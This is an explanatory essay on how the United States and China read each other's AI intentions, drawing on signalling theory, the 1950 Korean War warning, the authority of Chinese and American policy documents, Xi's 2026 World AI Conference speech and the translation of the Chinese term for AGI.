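# Reading and communicating signals of AI intentions between the United States and China

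## What a signal of intentions is and why it gets distorted

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government tries to work out how the other intends to use it. American officials study Chinese speeches, plans and spending, while Chinese officials study American strategy papers, export rules for advanced chips and the conduct of American companies. Each government also wants the other to understand and believe some of its own intentions. Their mutual suspicion predates today's AI. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) cites a 2012 Brookings Institution report which found that mutual distrust of long-term intentions had become a central concern between the two countries. Most of the vocabulary for the problem comes from the Cold War, when the same questions arose about armies and nuclear weapons.

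### Intention and capability

A state's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its intentions are what its government plans or wants to do. Outsiders can often observe capabilities, or enough of them to make an estimate, because troops and missile silos are physical. Intentions are harder to observe because they are held in the minds of a few people and in documents they keep secret. Intentions can also change, and sometimes they don't exist yet because the leaders are still arguing.

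States with different intentions can have the same military capabilities. Yarhi-Milo sorts adversaries into three types: expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power; opportunistic states, which would like to extend it but hold back when they expect to lose too much by trying; and status quo states, which want only to keep their relative position. Some theorists reply that arms are evidence of intention, since a state that cuts its forces gives up part of its means of attack. This evidence is much more useful when forces change sharply than when they stay the same.

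Preparing for everything a rival could do, without judging what it intends, is expensive, and the preparations can come too late. Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology*, an article on American warning intelligence during the Cold War, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning. Tactical warning comes from detection devices once an attack is under way and leaves a few hours at most. Strategic warning comes before the attack and depends on estimating what the enemy intends. In a crisis, intentions can matter more than capabilities. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to the military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go more than he needed to know how many missiles it had in Cuba.

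### Signals, indices and cheap talk

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action meant to tell another party something about the sender's intentions. An index is evidence about those intentions that the sender did not produce to inform others and cannot easily fake. Jack Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. If a minister announces that a new computing centre will serve weather forecasting, the announcement is a signal, and the contracts showing who has booked time on the machines are an index.

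Cheap talk is a statement that loses the sender nothing if it proves false. It deserves little weight because a government with peaceful plans and one with aggressive plans can both make the same speech, so the speech does not help anyone tell them apart. A costly signal is a statement or action that brings the sender a loss, either immediately or if the sender later goes back on it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, includes political, reputational and monetary losses.

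Cheap talk can still influence another state's decisions. In the 1870s, Russia considered war on Austria, and the German chancellor, Bismarck, responded only with a diplomatic message that Germany would not permit Austria's destruction. Robert Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, cites a Russian diplomat who wrote that Russia dropped the idea because of this message, and reports that the Tsar remained openly disturbed for days.

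An index is also less solid than it sounds, because an observer needs a theory to connect it with an intention. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. An analyst who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will take riots abroad as a sign of coming aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Signals have a related weakness. Jervis compared them to a language, as Rizwan Zeb (2023) recalls in *Nuclear Signalling and Escalation Risk in the India-Pakistan Context*, because their meaning depends on explicit or implicit agreement, and two governments may never have reached one.

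### How a message changes on its way

A message passes through several people between one government's plan and another government's decision. If the senders have not settled what they intend, the message is firmer than the plan behind it. The drafter often prefers vague words because a vague threat is easier to retreat from. The translator must choose one meaning where the original allows two, and readers of the translation do not see that there was a choice. The analyst interprets the translation to fit what he already expects, which Snyder gives as the central point of Jervis's work on perception. The policymaker, who has the least time, gives the most weight to vivid information.

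Yarhi-Milo tested the last two of these stages on British assessments of Nazi Germany and on American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The cases fitted what Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention better than they fitted many theorists' assumption that observers go by costly actions or changes in armament. On the selective attention account, leaders rely on their own theories and on impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and they sometimes pass over costly signals. Intelligence agencies rely on the military inventories they routinely count. The study leaves open whether either group judged correctly, but it implies that a sender faces at least two audiences in the same capital and that evidence that persuades one may not persuade the other.

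### Mirror-imaging and the security dilemma

Mirror-imaging means assuming that the other side thinks and decides the way one's own side does. An analyst imagines himself in the adversary's place but keeps his own information, fears and sense of which risks are worth taking. By the same habit, a government that knows its own moves are defensive tends to assume that everyone else can see this. According to Snyder's summary, Jervis found that leaders overestimate how much their opponents intend the harm they cause, and underestimate how much those opponents are reacting to the leaders' own earlier actions.

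Even without such errors, hostility can arise from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma's severity varies. Two states that want only to be left alone may still arm against each other if attack is easier than defence, or if nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Both can become safer at once when defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons are recognisable. Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence is easier matter as much as which one actually is.

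Suppose one government pays for an AI model that finds flaws in software, so that its banks and power companies can fix them. The same model can find flaws in another country's power grid. Analysts there cannot tell which use the first government intends, so they assume the worse one and ask for a model of their own. The first government's analysts then report that request as a threat.

Better understanding would not resolve every such quarrel. Jervis noted in *War and Misperception* (1988) that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately, and he did not think that conciliatory gestures by one side were a simple solution.

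### China's warning of autumn 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. The force's landing at Inchon on 15 September turned the war in its favour. On 27 September President Truman authorised General Douglas MacArthur to pursue the North Korean army across the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. The United States had no reliable way to communicate with the new Communist government in Beijing, so on the night of 2–3 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, gave the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, a message for Prime Minister Nehru.

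The Chinese text is in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, *women yao guan* (我们要管). The verb *guan* can mean to manage, to take charge of or to concern oneself with something, and the archive's English summary uses "take charge of the issue". Zhou did not explicitly mention sending troops. He also asked for an end to the fighting, the withdrawal of foreign forces and a settlement through the United Nations. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, but Delhi would need about eighteen to receive his telegram and act on it.

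On 5 October the State Department relayed the warning to its embassies in a circular telegram from the Acting Secretary of State, James Webb (1950). In this version, China would send troops across the frontier to help defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Compared with the Chinese record, this version is more explicit about the threat, spells out an exemption that the record at most implies, and omits the proposal for a settlement. The Chinese record was published only in 1990, in an official selection of Zhou's papers, and may not contain everything that passed between the two men. Still, the comparison rules out vague wording as the reason the warning failed, because Washington received a version that was blunter than the original and closer to what China later did.

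Part of the trouble was that officials in Washington and London distrusted the messenger. They called him "Panicky Panikkar" and suspected him of Communist sympathies, according to the Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal*. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) dismissed earlier warnings relayed by India, telling Truman on 2 October that the Indian government was biased against American actions in Korea.

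Mirror-imaging did more damage. Even before Zhou spoke, Alan Kirk, the American ambassador in Moscow, had heard from British and Dutch colleagues that Beijing was thinking of intervening. In a telegram to Secretary of State Dean Acheson on 29 September 1950, Kirk judged a bluff more likely. He reasoned that the logical time to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces held only a corner of the peninsula and a mass of Chinese infantry would have been decisive. That made sense for a government that wanted to conquer South Korea, but one afraid of an American army on its border had no reason to act until that army approached. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007), a study of the American archives, found the same reasoning in the CIA and in MacArthur, who told Truman on 15 October that the Chinese would be slaughtered if they came. Acheson thought that intervention would be "sheer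 madness".

Acheson and Truman also believed Beijing understood that their aims were limited, because they had said so repeatedly. But in June Truman had sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, American aircraft had accidentally struck Manchuria, and the war aim had grown from rescuing South Korea to unifying the peninsula. Ovodenko concludes that these actions outweighed the reassurances. Washington dismissed China's statements as cheap talk but expected China to take American statements at face value.

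The CIA's own historians mainly blamed a different mistake. The *Study of CIA Reporting on Chinese Communist Intervention in the Korean War* (1955) found that the agency never doubted China's capability to intervene, but often misread the signs of its intentions because it misjudged Communist strategy, above all Soviet strategy. An estimate of 12 October 1950 reported "no convincing indications of an actual Chinese Communist intention" to intervene on a full scale, and called such action improbable that year unless Moscow had decided on global war. P. K. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, points out that this reading of Soviet caution was correct. But Soviet caution did not determine what China would do. On 13 October, Mao Zedong reported in a telegram to Zhou Enlai (1950) that the Politburo had agreed to send troops, which it was ready to do even without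 Soviet air support.

Some officials in Washington took China's warnings seriously. Thomas Patton (2002), in *A Personal Perspective*, called Rose's article unbalanced and unfair to the analysts of the time, and archival records support him at least in part. Ovodenko shows that concern rose from July onwards. On 3 October, after Truman had already given the order to cross the 38th parallel, the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that Zhou's threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff", and another official, U. Alexis Johnson, proposed sending only South Korean troops north.

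The sceptics had a better argument than they knew, because China's intention was unsettled. *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016) reports that Mao told the Soviet Union and North Korea on 3 October that China would not send troops, and that Zhou later travelled to see Stalin with plans both for sending them and for staying out. Rose writes that Mao promised Stalin the opposite on 2 October, so the sources conflict on those days. If the 2016 account is right, even someone who knew exactly what China's leaders were thinking on the morning the warning arrived could have reported only a conditional decision, which American policy was about to influence.

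There were plenty of indices that might have helped. Reports described troops massing in Manchuria and civilians cleared from the border to hide military activity. In September, James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, suggested that any such troops had been "planted for U.S. consumption". In Jervis's terms, he was treating an index as a false signal. His suspicion fits badly with preparations that the Chinese were trying to conceal, though it was reasonable for troops on open display.

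Within four days of MacArthur's assurance, Chinese divisions were crossing the Yalu River into Korea. Ovodenko puts the force at more than 300,000; on 1 November the CIA counted between 15,000 and 20,000. As late as 7 November, John Davies of the State Department wrote in a draft memorandum, *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), that the intervention might be "essentially a bluff". The main Chinese offensive came at the end of that month and drove the UN forces back south of the 38th parallel.

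Governments should not believe every threat. George Perkovich (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that observers who exaggerate nuclear threats can weaken a country's resolve, and that people get used to alarms and stop preparing when the feared attack does not come.

### Why AI is harder to read than missiles

The analysts of 1950 at least knew whose intentions they were trying to read and what an army was for, and both are less certain with AI. Private companies lead much of the work, and CSET notes that their incentives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered, so a company's announcement may reveal little about its government's plans. The technology has civil and military uses, often in the same model, which removes the visible difference between offensive and defensive arms that can ease a security dilemma. Software is also hard to count. A satellite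 can photograph a missile silo or a data centre, but not the purpose of a training run inside the building, and a finished model is a file that its owner can copy without leaving anything to photograph. Jervis held that signals work like a language, but the two governments are exchanging them without an agreed vocabulary. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed threshold even among English speakers, and one common Chinese term can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI".

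## Who is speaking, and what the document commits them to

Presidents, ministries, newspapers, scholars and company founders all make statements about their country's goals in AI. Foreign readers often quote them interchangeably, though few of these speakers can turn their words into policy. The first step in reading a statement is therefore to rank its source by authority, meaning its power to decide what the government does. A high-ranking speaker may still be insincere, but a sincere statement from one will have more effect on policy.

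### Chinese sources, from Xi down

Xi Jinping heads both the Communist Party and the state, and officials copy his phrases into their own plans, so his words carry more weight than anyone else's. For years his fullest remarks on AI came at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina collection of special  comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin points out that outsiders see only summaries of those sessions. A subject's absence from a summary is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't discussed. Xi's public speeches show which concerns have reached the top leadership and which words officials will soon repeat, but they rarely show which agency will act, when, or with what money.

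The party's Central Committee and the State Council, the executive branch of the government, rank below Xi. They draw up five-year plans in sequence. For the newest plan, the Central Committee issued recommendations, available in English as CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. The State Council then drafted the plan, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, approved it. Ministries and provinces have to respond to a State Council document, so it shows what the central government has settled on, though not whether a province in debt can afford to comply.

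Ministries fill in the details, so their documents are the best place to look for numbers. But each ministry has its own interests and cannot give orders to others of the same rank, so a plan that several agencies have signed is more likely to survive than one that a single ministry is promoting.

The party uses commentaries in its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, and its theory journal, *Qiushi*, to explain to officials how they should understand a decision. These commentaries seldom contain a new decision. Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026), published six days after a speech by Xi, went over his four main points and added praise from abroad. Scholars at think tanks sometimes advise the government and sometimes only explain its policies. A Fudan University scholar's appearance in a state television item on the same speech, CCTV News' *Promoting AI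 for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), is evidence of the official line. Scholars' public disagreement is better evidence that a question is still open.

Company founders know their own firms well but are poor guides to state policy. In Shanghai in July 2026, heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or modify a model (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). That month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin gives three possible explanations, all consistent with the laboratory heads being honest: the laboratories had not yet heard, the government was divided, or officials had a narrower restriction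 in mind.

### American sources, from the president down

An executive order binds federal agencies and shows what the administration wants them to do now. It cannot authorize spending that Congress has not approved. The next president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

A president's social media post is the quickest guide to what he wants, but it has no legal force and is the easiest statement for him to abandon. In December 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department published the rule setting the conditions for those sales in January 2026.

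Agency rules can stop a shipment at the border. Strategies are less binding because they mix instructions with slogans. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), quotes the US AI Action Plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase too vague for officials to act on.

Congress can bind a president through legislation and its control of spending, but most bills fail. In the summer of 2026, Graylin and colleagues were following the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose sponsors wanted to add tighter limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. A bill that Congress has not passed shows only what its supporters want. Advisory commissions have even less power. When one proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024, the government had no duty to act on it.

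Chief executives of AI companies rank last in authority, although they get the most attention. In early 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted an equivalent within 12 to 24 months. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, notes that markets react to such remarks and that the executives stand to gain whether or not they meet their predicted dates. The remarks are evidence of what the companies are trying to build, but they provide little evidence of Washington's plans.

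Costigan also writes that the public conversation about AGI mostly follows the laboratories in the United States, while in China companies take their cues from officials. Analysts who assume the other country works like their own could therefore misjudge a speaker's authority. An American might think a Chinese founder sets the national agenda, and a Chinese official might think Altman speaks for the White House.

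### What makes a plan a commitment

Even a document signed by the most senior official can bind nobody. Five features make a plan harder to drop quietly. First, it names a responsible agency, because nobody can be blamed when a task belongs to "all regions and departments". Second, it commits a stated sum of money, which counts for more than an instruction to increase support. Third, it sets deadlines for results that can be counted. Fourth, the government uses those targets to evaluate officials, so their careers depend on meeting them. Fifth, follow-up documents show that lower-level officials have started work.

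Each of these features makes a statement more like a costly signal. It also makes the statement more like an index, because a government writes instructions to its own officials mainly to get something done.

The Chinese government uses targets to judge officials, a practice with no close American equivalent. Planners label their main targets either "binding" or "indicative" (some translators write "anticipatory"), and the government enforces the binding ones with strict accountability. Zhou Li'an of Peking University, who has studied the effect of such pressure, describes it as a tournament for promotion. According to the profile in China Policy's *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?* (2026), competition over simple numbers can motivate officials to act on high-profile issues but also lead them to neglect everything else.

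Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build data centres for AI to meet regional and national targets, often without regard to power supply or demand. A target that affects careers therefore predicts construction well, but useful capacity much less reliably. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors also assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so a mayor has reason to support AI where it helps with those.

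China's five-year plans have had their own legal basis since March 2026. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) presents the new law as formalising a long-standing system. The consultancy China Policy argues that the law also transfers discretion from local governments and ministries to the centre, with legal penalties for officials who fail to carry out a plan. However, China Policy finds the link between plans and budgets weak and the accountability rules too vague to be very effective. The final text, which Wei (2026) presents alongside the earlier drafts, defines a "national development plan" as only the five-year plan and any long-range goals attached to it. A separate State Council document on AI falls outside that definition, though the five-year plan can incorporate its contents.

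Three Chinese documents on AI compare as follows.

| Test | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | "AI+" opinions (2025) | 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agency | An office in the science ministry | The National Development and Reform Commission, as coordinator | Regions and departments, under the State Council and the party |
| Money | Existing state funds, with the market in the lead | More fiscal support, no sum | Priority for the plan's major projects in central spending |
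| Deadlines | 2020, 2025 and 2030, with industry sizes | 2027 and 2030, with adoption rates; 2035, without one | 2030, with no AI adoption rate |
| Judging officials | Yearly reviews of progress, no stated effect on careers | None | Binding targets for some fields, none of them AI |
| Follow-up | A three-year action plan within five months | Plans for manufacturing, energy and education | Mid-term and final evaluations still to come |

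### The 2017 plan and its 2030 goal

China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) had published a full English translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)*, by 1 August. The plan called for China to match the advanced level worldwide by 2020, with a core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, China was to lead the world in some AI technologies and applications, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry of more than 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion.

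DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by the plan's translators, described the plan as full of vague and grandiose ambitions, which it considered typical of such documents, but also found "real signals and measures worthy of attention". Other Americans took the plan's dates more literally. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. His dates were close to the plan's, but he presented its goals as a forecast and left out that the 2025 goal covered only some technologies.

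Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing". They wrote that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". If the companies moved first, their later success is weak evidence that the plan worked. The best early evidence of serious intent was a follow-up document of December 2017, in which the industry ministry set out its work up to 2020. Triolo and Kania, in *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, noted that it contained concrete metrics of progress, which the goal of becoming a "primary innovation center" lacked.

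Nine years on, the results are mixed and partly impossible to judge. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, put China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. That would meet the 2030 target four years early if the category is the same as the "AI core industry" of 2017, but it may well be broader. The plan also called for an initial body of AI laws and regulations by 2025. China has had rules on AI-generated content since 2023, but in August 2025 the State Council still listed AI legislation among the work to be advanced. The plan was a fair guide to China's ambition in AI but didn't predict well how China would succeed. The scientific breakthroughs it listed for 2030 were in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and did not include large language models, on which Chinese companies have since built their reputation.

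### "AI+" and the 90 percent target

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, a programme for putting AI to use in industry, science, consumption, public services and government. The opinions set targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 (CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council*, 2025). The State Council gave coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, whereas it had placed the 2017 plan's office in the science ministry. The change fits a shift of emphasis from research to use.

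In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati considers the percentages aspirational and cites observers who regard them as signals to party officials and firms about where the centre wants their efforts to go. Arcesati thinks a foreign reader would miss this purpose by taking the 90 percent as a forecast, or by waiting until 2030 to declare the policy a failure. The opinions support this reading because they don't define the rate, and 70 percent of people, companies or devices would be three very different achievements. They also count AI-powered smartphones, cars and home appliances among smart devices, so ordinary replacement of old phones might account for much of the progress.

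Targets of this kind can still have consequences. In January 2026 eight agencies published a follow-up on manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 they want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses widely adopted and 1,000 model enterprises for others to copy. Progress on these targets can be counted, although "high-quality" can be interpreted loosely. CSET's translators found the appendices unusually detailed for a national AI policy. Other follow-ups cover energy and schools, the latter in the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, also translated by CSET.

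There is less evidence of results. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Premier Li Qiang told the legislature in March 2026 that industrial use of AI had sped up and that new devices kept appearing, which could be true at almost any rate of adoption. Arcesati has doubts about whether the programme will deliver, since many local governments that have embraced it are short of cash and many AI companies struggle to make a profit. Arcesati would rather measure output per worker than the number of robots in factories, because officials can install robots to please the central government whether or not anyone needs them.

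### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The first page of EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, says that the plan "sets out the strategic intentions of the state". Few governments give foreign analysts such a direct statement of their intentions. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

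The plan's list of 20 main indicators is a better measure of commitment than a count of mentions, which measures attention. Eight of the indicators are binding, covering years of schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The three innovation indicators (research spending, patents and the size of the digital economy) are all indicative. According to the plan's final chapter, the government will divide up and assign responsibility for binding targets, while it will create favourable conditions for indicative ones.

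No AI adoption rate appears among the 20, although the State Council had published the 90 percent figure for the same year only seven months earlier. Planners could have held officials to that figure by including it, but they did not. This omission is probably the strongest support for Arcesati's reading. The plan does include the "AI+" initiative itself, which gives the initiative a firmer legal basis than it had in 2025.

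The plan's wording also varies in strength. It commits China to a grain capacity of around 725 million tonnes, but offers only "feasibility studies" for very large AI computing clusters and "exploring pathways" for AGI. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, finds the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". He also draws an inference from what the plan repeats. The previous plan had a single call to strengthen the role of companies in innovation, and the new one devotes a chapter to it, which he takes as a tacit admission that the earlier effort had not solved the problem.

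China may well do more than its planners have made binding. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, also in the DigiChina collection, notes that Chinese clean-energy plans have tended to promise too little. China added about 950 gigawatts of solar power during the previous plan, far more than that plan had suggested. AI may also receive money that the plan does not commit. Paul Triolo reports that in the same month some large banks were aiming for about 30 percent growth in lending to innovative companies. Charles Sun of Yale describes a Finance Ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing, and electricity subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres running Chinese chips. Zhipu AI adapted its models to such chips before the plan was final. Sun argues that the state need not order companies to build particular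 models if it can make its preferred choice the cheapest one.

### One speech, several readings

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the event's nine years. Although the speaker had the highest possible rank and the full text was public, specialists interpreted his intentions differently.

Xi's four main points were that countries should develop AI openly, keep it secure and under human control, respect the diversity of civilisations, and govern it together, with an important role for the United Nations. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. Towards the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

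The press immediately disagreed about Xi's speech. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, saw a gesture of cooperation, while Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, saw a vision meant to challenge American dominance. Both readings can be right, since a country can offer to share its technology in order to win supporters from a rival. Costigan, in the DigiChina forum on the speech, says that policymakers in Washington may dismiss the lines about cultural diversity, but that Xi was addressing the many countries with no leading AI laboratory of their own.

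The tests of commitment support this reading. Xi's most specific promises were to developing countries: 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six named groups of states, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Delivery on each of these can be counted, whereas the passage on loss of control specified no agency, sum or date.

The specialists differed on openness more in emphasis than in substance. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, puts it at the centre of all four points and regards it as a long-term strategy that goes well beyond releasing model weights. Loke infers that Beijing rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. Schaefer also heard a renewed commitment to open-source AI, but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. The press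 reports of possible export controls on models fit Schaefer's account better but do not refute Loke's, because a government can restrict its most powerful models and still share a great deal.

The sharpest disagreement was over safety. Triolo called the passage groundbreaking and read it as a sign that outsiders should take China's growing community of safety researchers seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to mention safety last, if at all, and Lu thinks they now have more reason to address it because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Graylin concluded at the same conference that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China. His contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" mainly as control of information, and the laboratories treated it as a matter of compliance.

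Much of this conflict comes from the rank of the people each observer was listening to. Triolo and Lu were interpreting Xi, and Triolo had also spent time with safety institutes. Graylin was reporting on regulators and companies several levels below Xi. Both accounts could be accurate in July 2026 if a new concern had reached the top leadership but not yet the regulators and companies. New testing requirements or funding for safety research would be evidence of that concern. If neither appears, Graylin's contacts were the better guide.

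Arcesati is more cautious than either side. This was Xi's first known public mention of loss of control specific to AI, but he had raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. "Control" has also meant many things in Chinese policy, from political control to a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether the leadership fears what Western researchers call misalignment, an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. The best hint is Xi's distinction between two kinds of risk, *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生). The official English translation is "inherent and secondary". Loke explains them as risks internal and external to AI systems, and sees an overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse, respectively. But *yansheng* literally means "derived", and a risk that derives from an AI system need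 not come from a person misusing it.

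## Translating the terms that carry the meaning

The official translation of *yansheng* as "secondary" is defensible, but an English reader may take it to mean a lesser risk, which the Chinese word does not imply. Policymakers who read the other country's texts in translation cannot see these choices. The choices usually matter little, but for a few terms in AI policy, two equally correct translations imply different intentions.

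A translator can take four precautions. The simplest is to keep the original term beside the translation, so that readers know other translations were possible. The translator should also check how the same body uses the term in its other texts, since a ministry's own usage is better evidence of what it means than a dictionary is. If two translations would lead to different policies, the translator should give both and explain why one is preferable. Finally, a second translator who has not seen the original should translate the result back into the source language, and the first should recheck any differences in substance.

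This last check is good for catching mistakes but not ambiguity. "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" both translate back into Chinese as the same phrase, so either translation would pass.

### AGI or "general-purpose AI"

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can be translated as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese for AI, and *tongyong* means general, universal or fit for many uses. In the spring of 2023, the Politburo stressed developing it in the readout of a meeting. China's top leaders had never used the term before, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic. An American who reads "AGI" in a translation of the readout may infer that China's leaders had set out to build machines as capable as people, while one who reads "general-purpose AI" may infer that the leaders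 had noticed ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, and wanted Chinese companies to make something similar.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, argues for the more modest reading. Central documents seldom use the term. The State Council's 2017 plan uses it once, in a line about "data-driven" mathematical models and theories (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论), and the "AI+" initiative does not refer to it directly. City governments use it more freely, as Beijing's did in its 2023 support measures, but they promise the same computing power, data, models and applications that they promise for AI in general. Company founders use the term differently from governments. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek used the English letters "AGI" to name his company's goal.

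Chan's main evidence is a *People's Daily* article published after the Politburo meeting. The article contrasts specialised AI (专用人工智能), which can do only particular tasks, with *tongyong* AI, which can combine text, images and speech and apply what it has learned to a new task. Chan is right to look to a party commentary for the official meaning, but the article also uses the phrase "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and describes a system that can generalise "like a person" (像人一样). "Strong AI" is an older English term that many people use for something close to AGI. This weakens Chan's case, although companies were already trying to build the abilities in the article's example into chatbots in 2023.

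William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two specialists at CSET, take the opposite view in an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*. They trace the Chinese phrase to Pei Wang, who proposed it as a name for the same concept as "AGI", the term his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but had kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that the documents use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

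An author who adds "AGI" in brackets settles the translation only for that text, because a scientist and a party drafter can use the same phrase differently, whatever its inventor meant. The industry ministry made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a focus of one funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, a tiny number compared with American clusters. The believer cites a February 2025 *People's Daily* article by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi. It described a transition "from weak AI to strong AI". If "strong AI" still meant what it had meant in the same newspaper in 2023, then *tongyong rengong zhineng* was something China had not yet reached.

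The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved a month after Chan's article appeared, supplied better evidence. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest post for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian points to two consecutive sentences in the plan. In the first, the planners call for exploring pathways towards 通用人工智能. In the second, they call for advancing 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", alongside industry-specific models. Qian accepts that a reader could safely take the 2017 phrase to mean general-purpose AI, but argues that the 2026 plan can't be read that way.

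Qian is probably right. If 通用人工智能 meant today's general-purpose models, the planners would be looking for a path to something and then, in the next sentence, telling companies to deploy it. They evidently had in mind something further off, so "AGI" is the better translation. The argument is not conclusive, because both phrases begin with *tongyong* and the planners define neither. A careful translator should still give both renderings for the 2023 readout.

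A correctly translated term can still be misunderstood. According to Qian, American laboratories expect AGI to come from software that improves itself, chiefly by writing code, whereas many Chinese scientists expect it to need a body, or at least long experience of the physical world. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to their physical and social surroundings. The planners name "embodied AI" among the technologies to encourage in the same sentence as 通用人工智能 (AGI). An American who reads "AGI" there and pictures an automated programmer may be picturing a different kind of machine from the one the planners have in mind.

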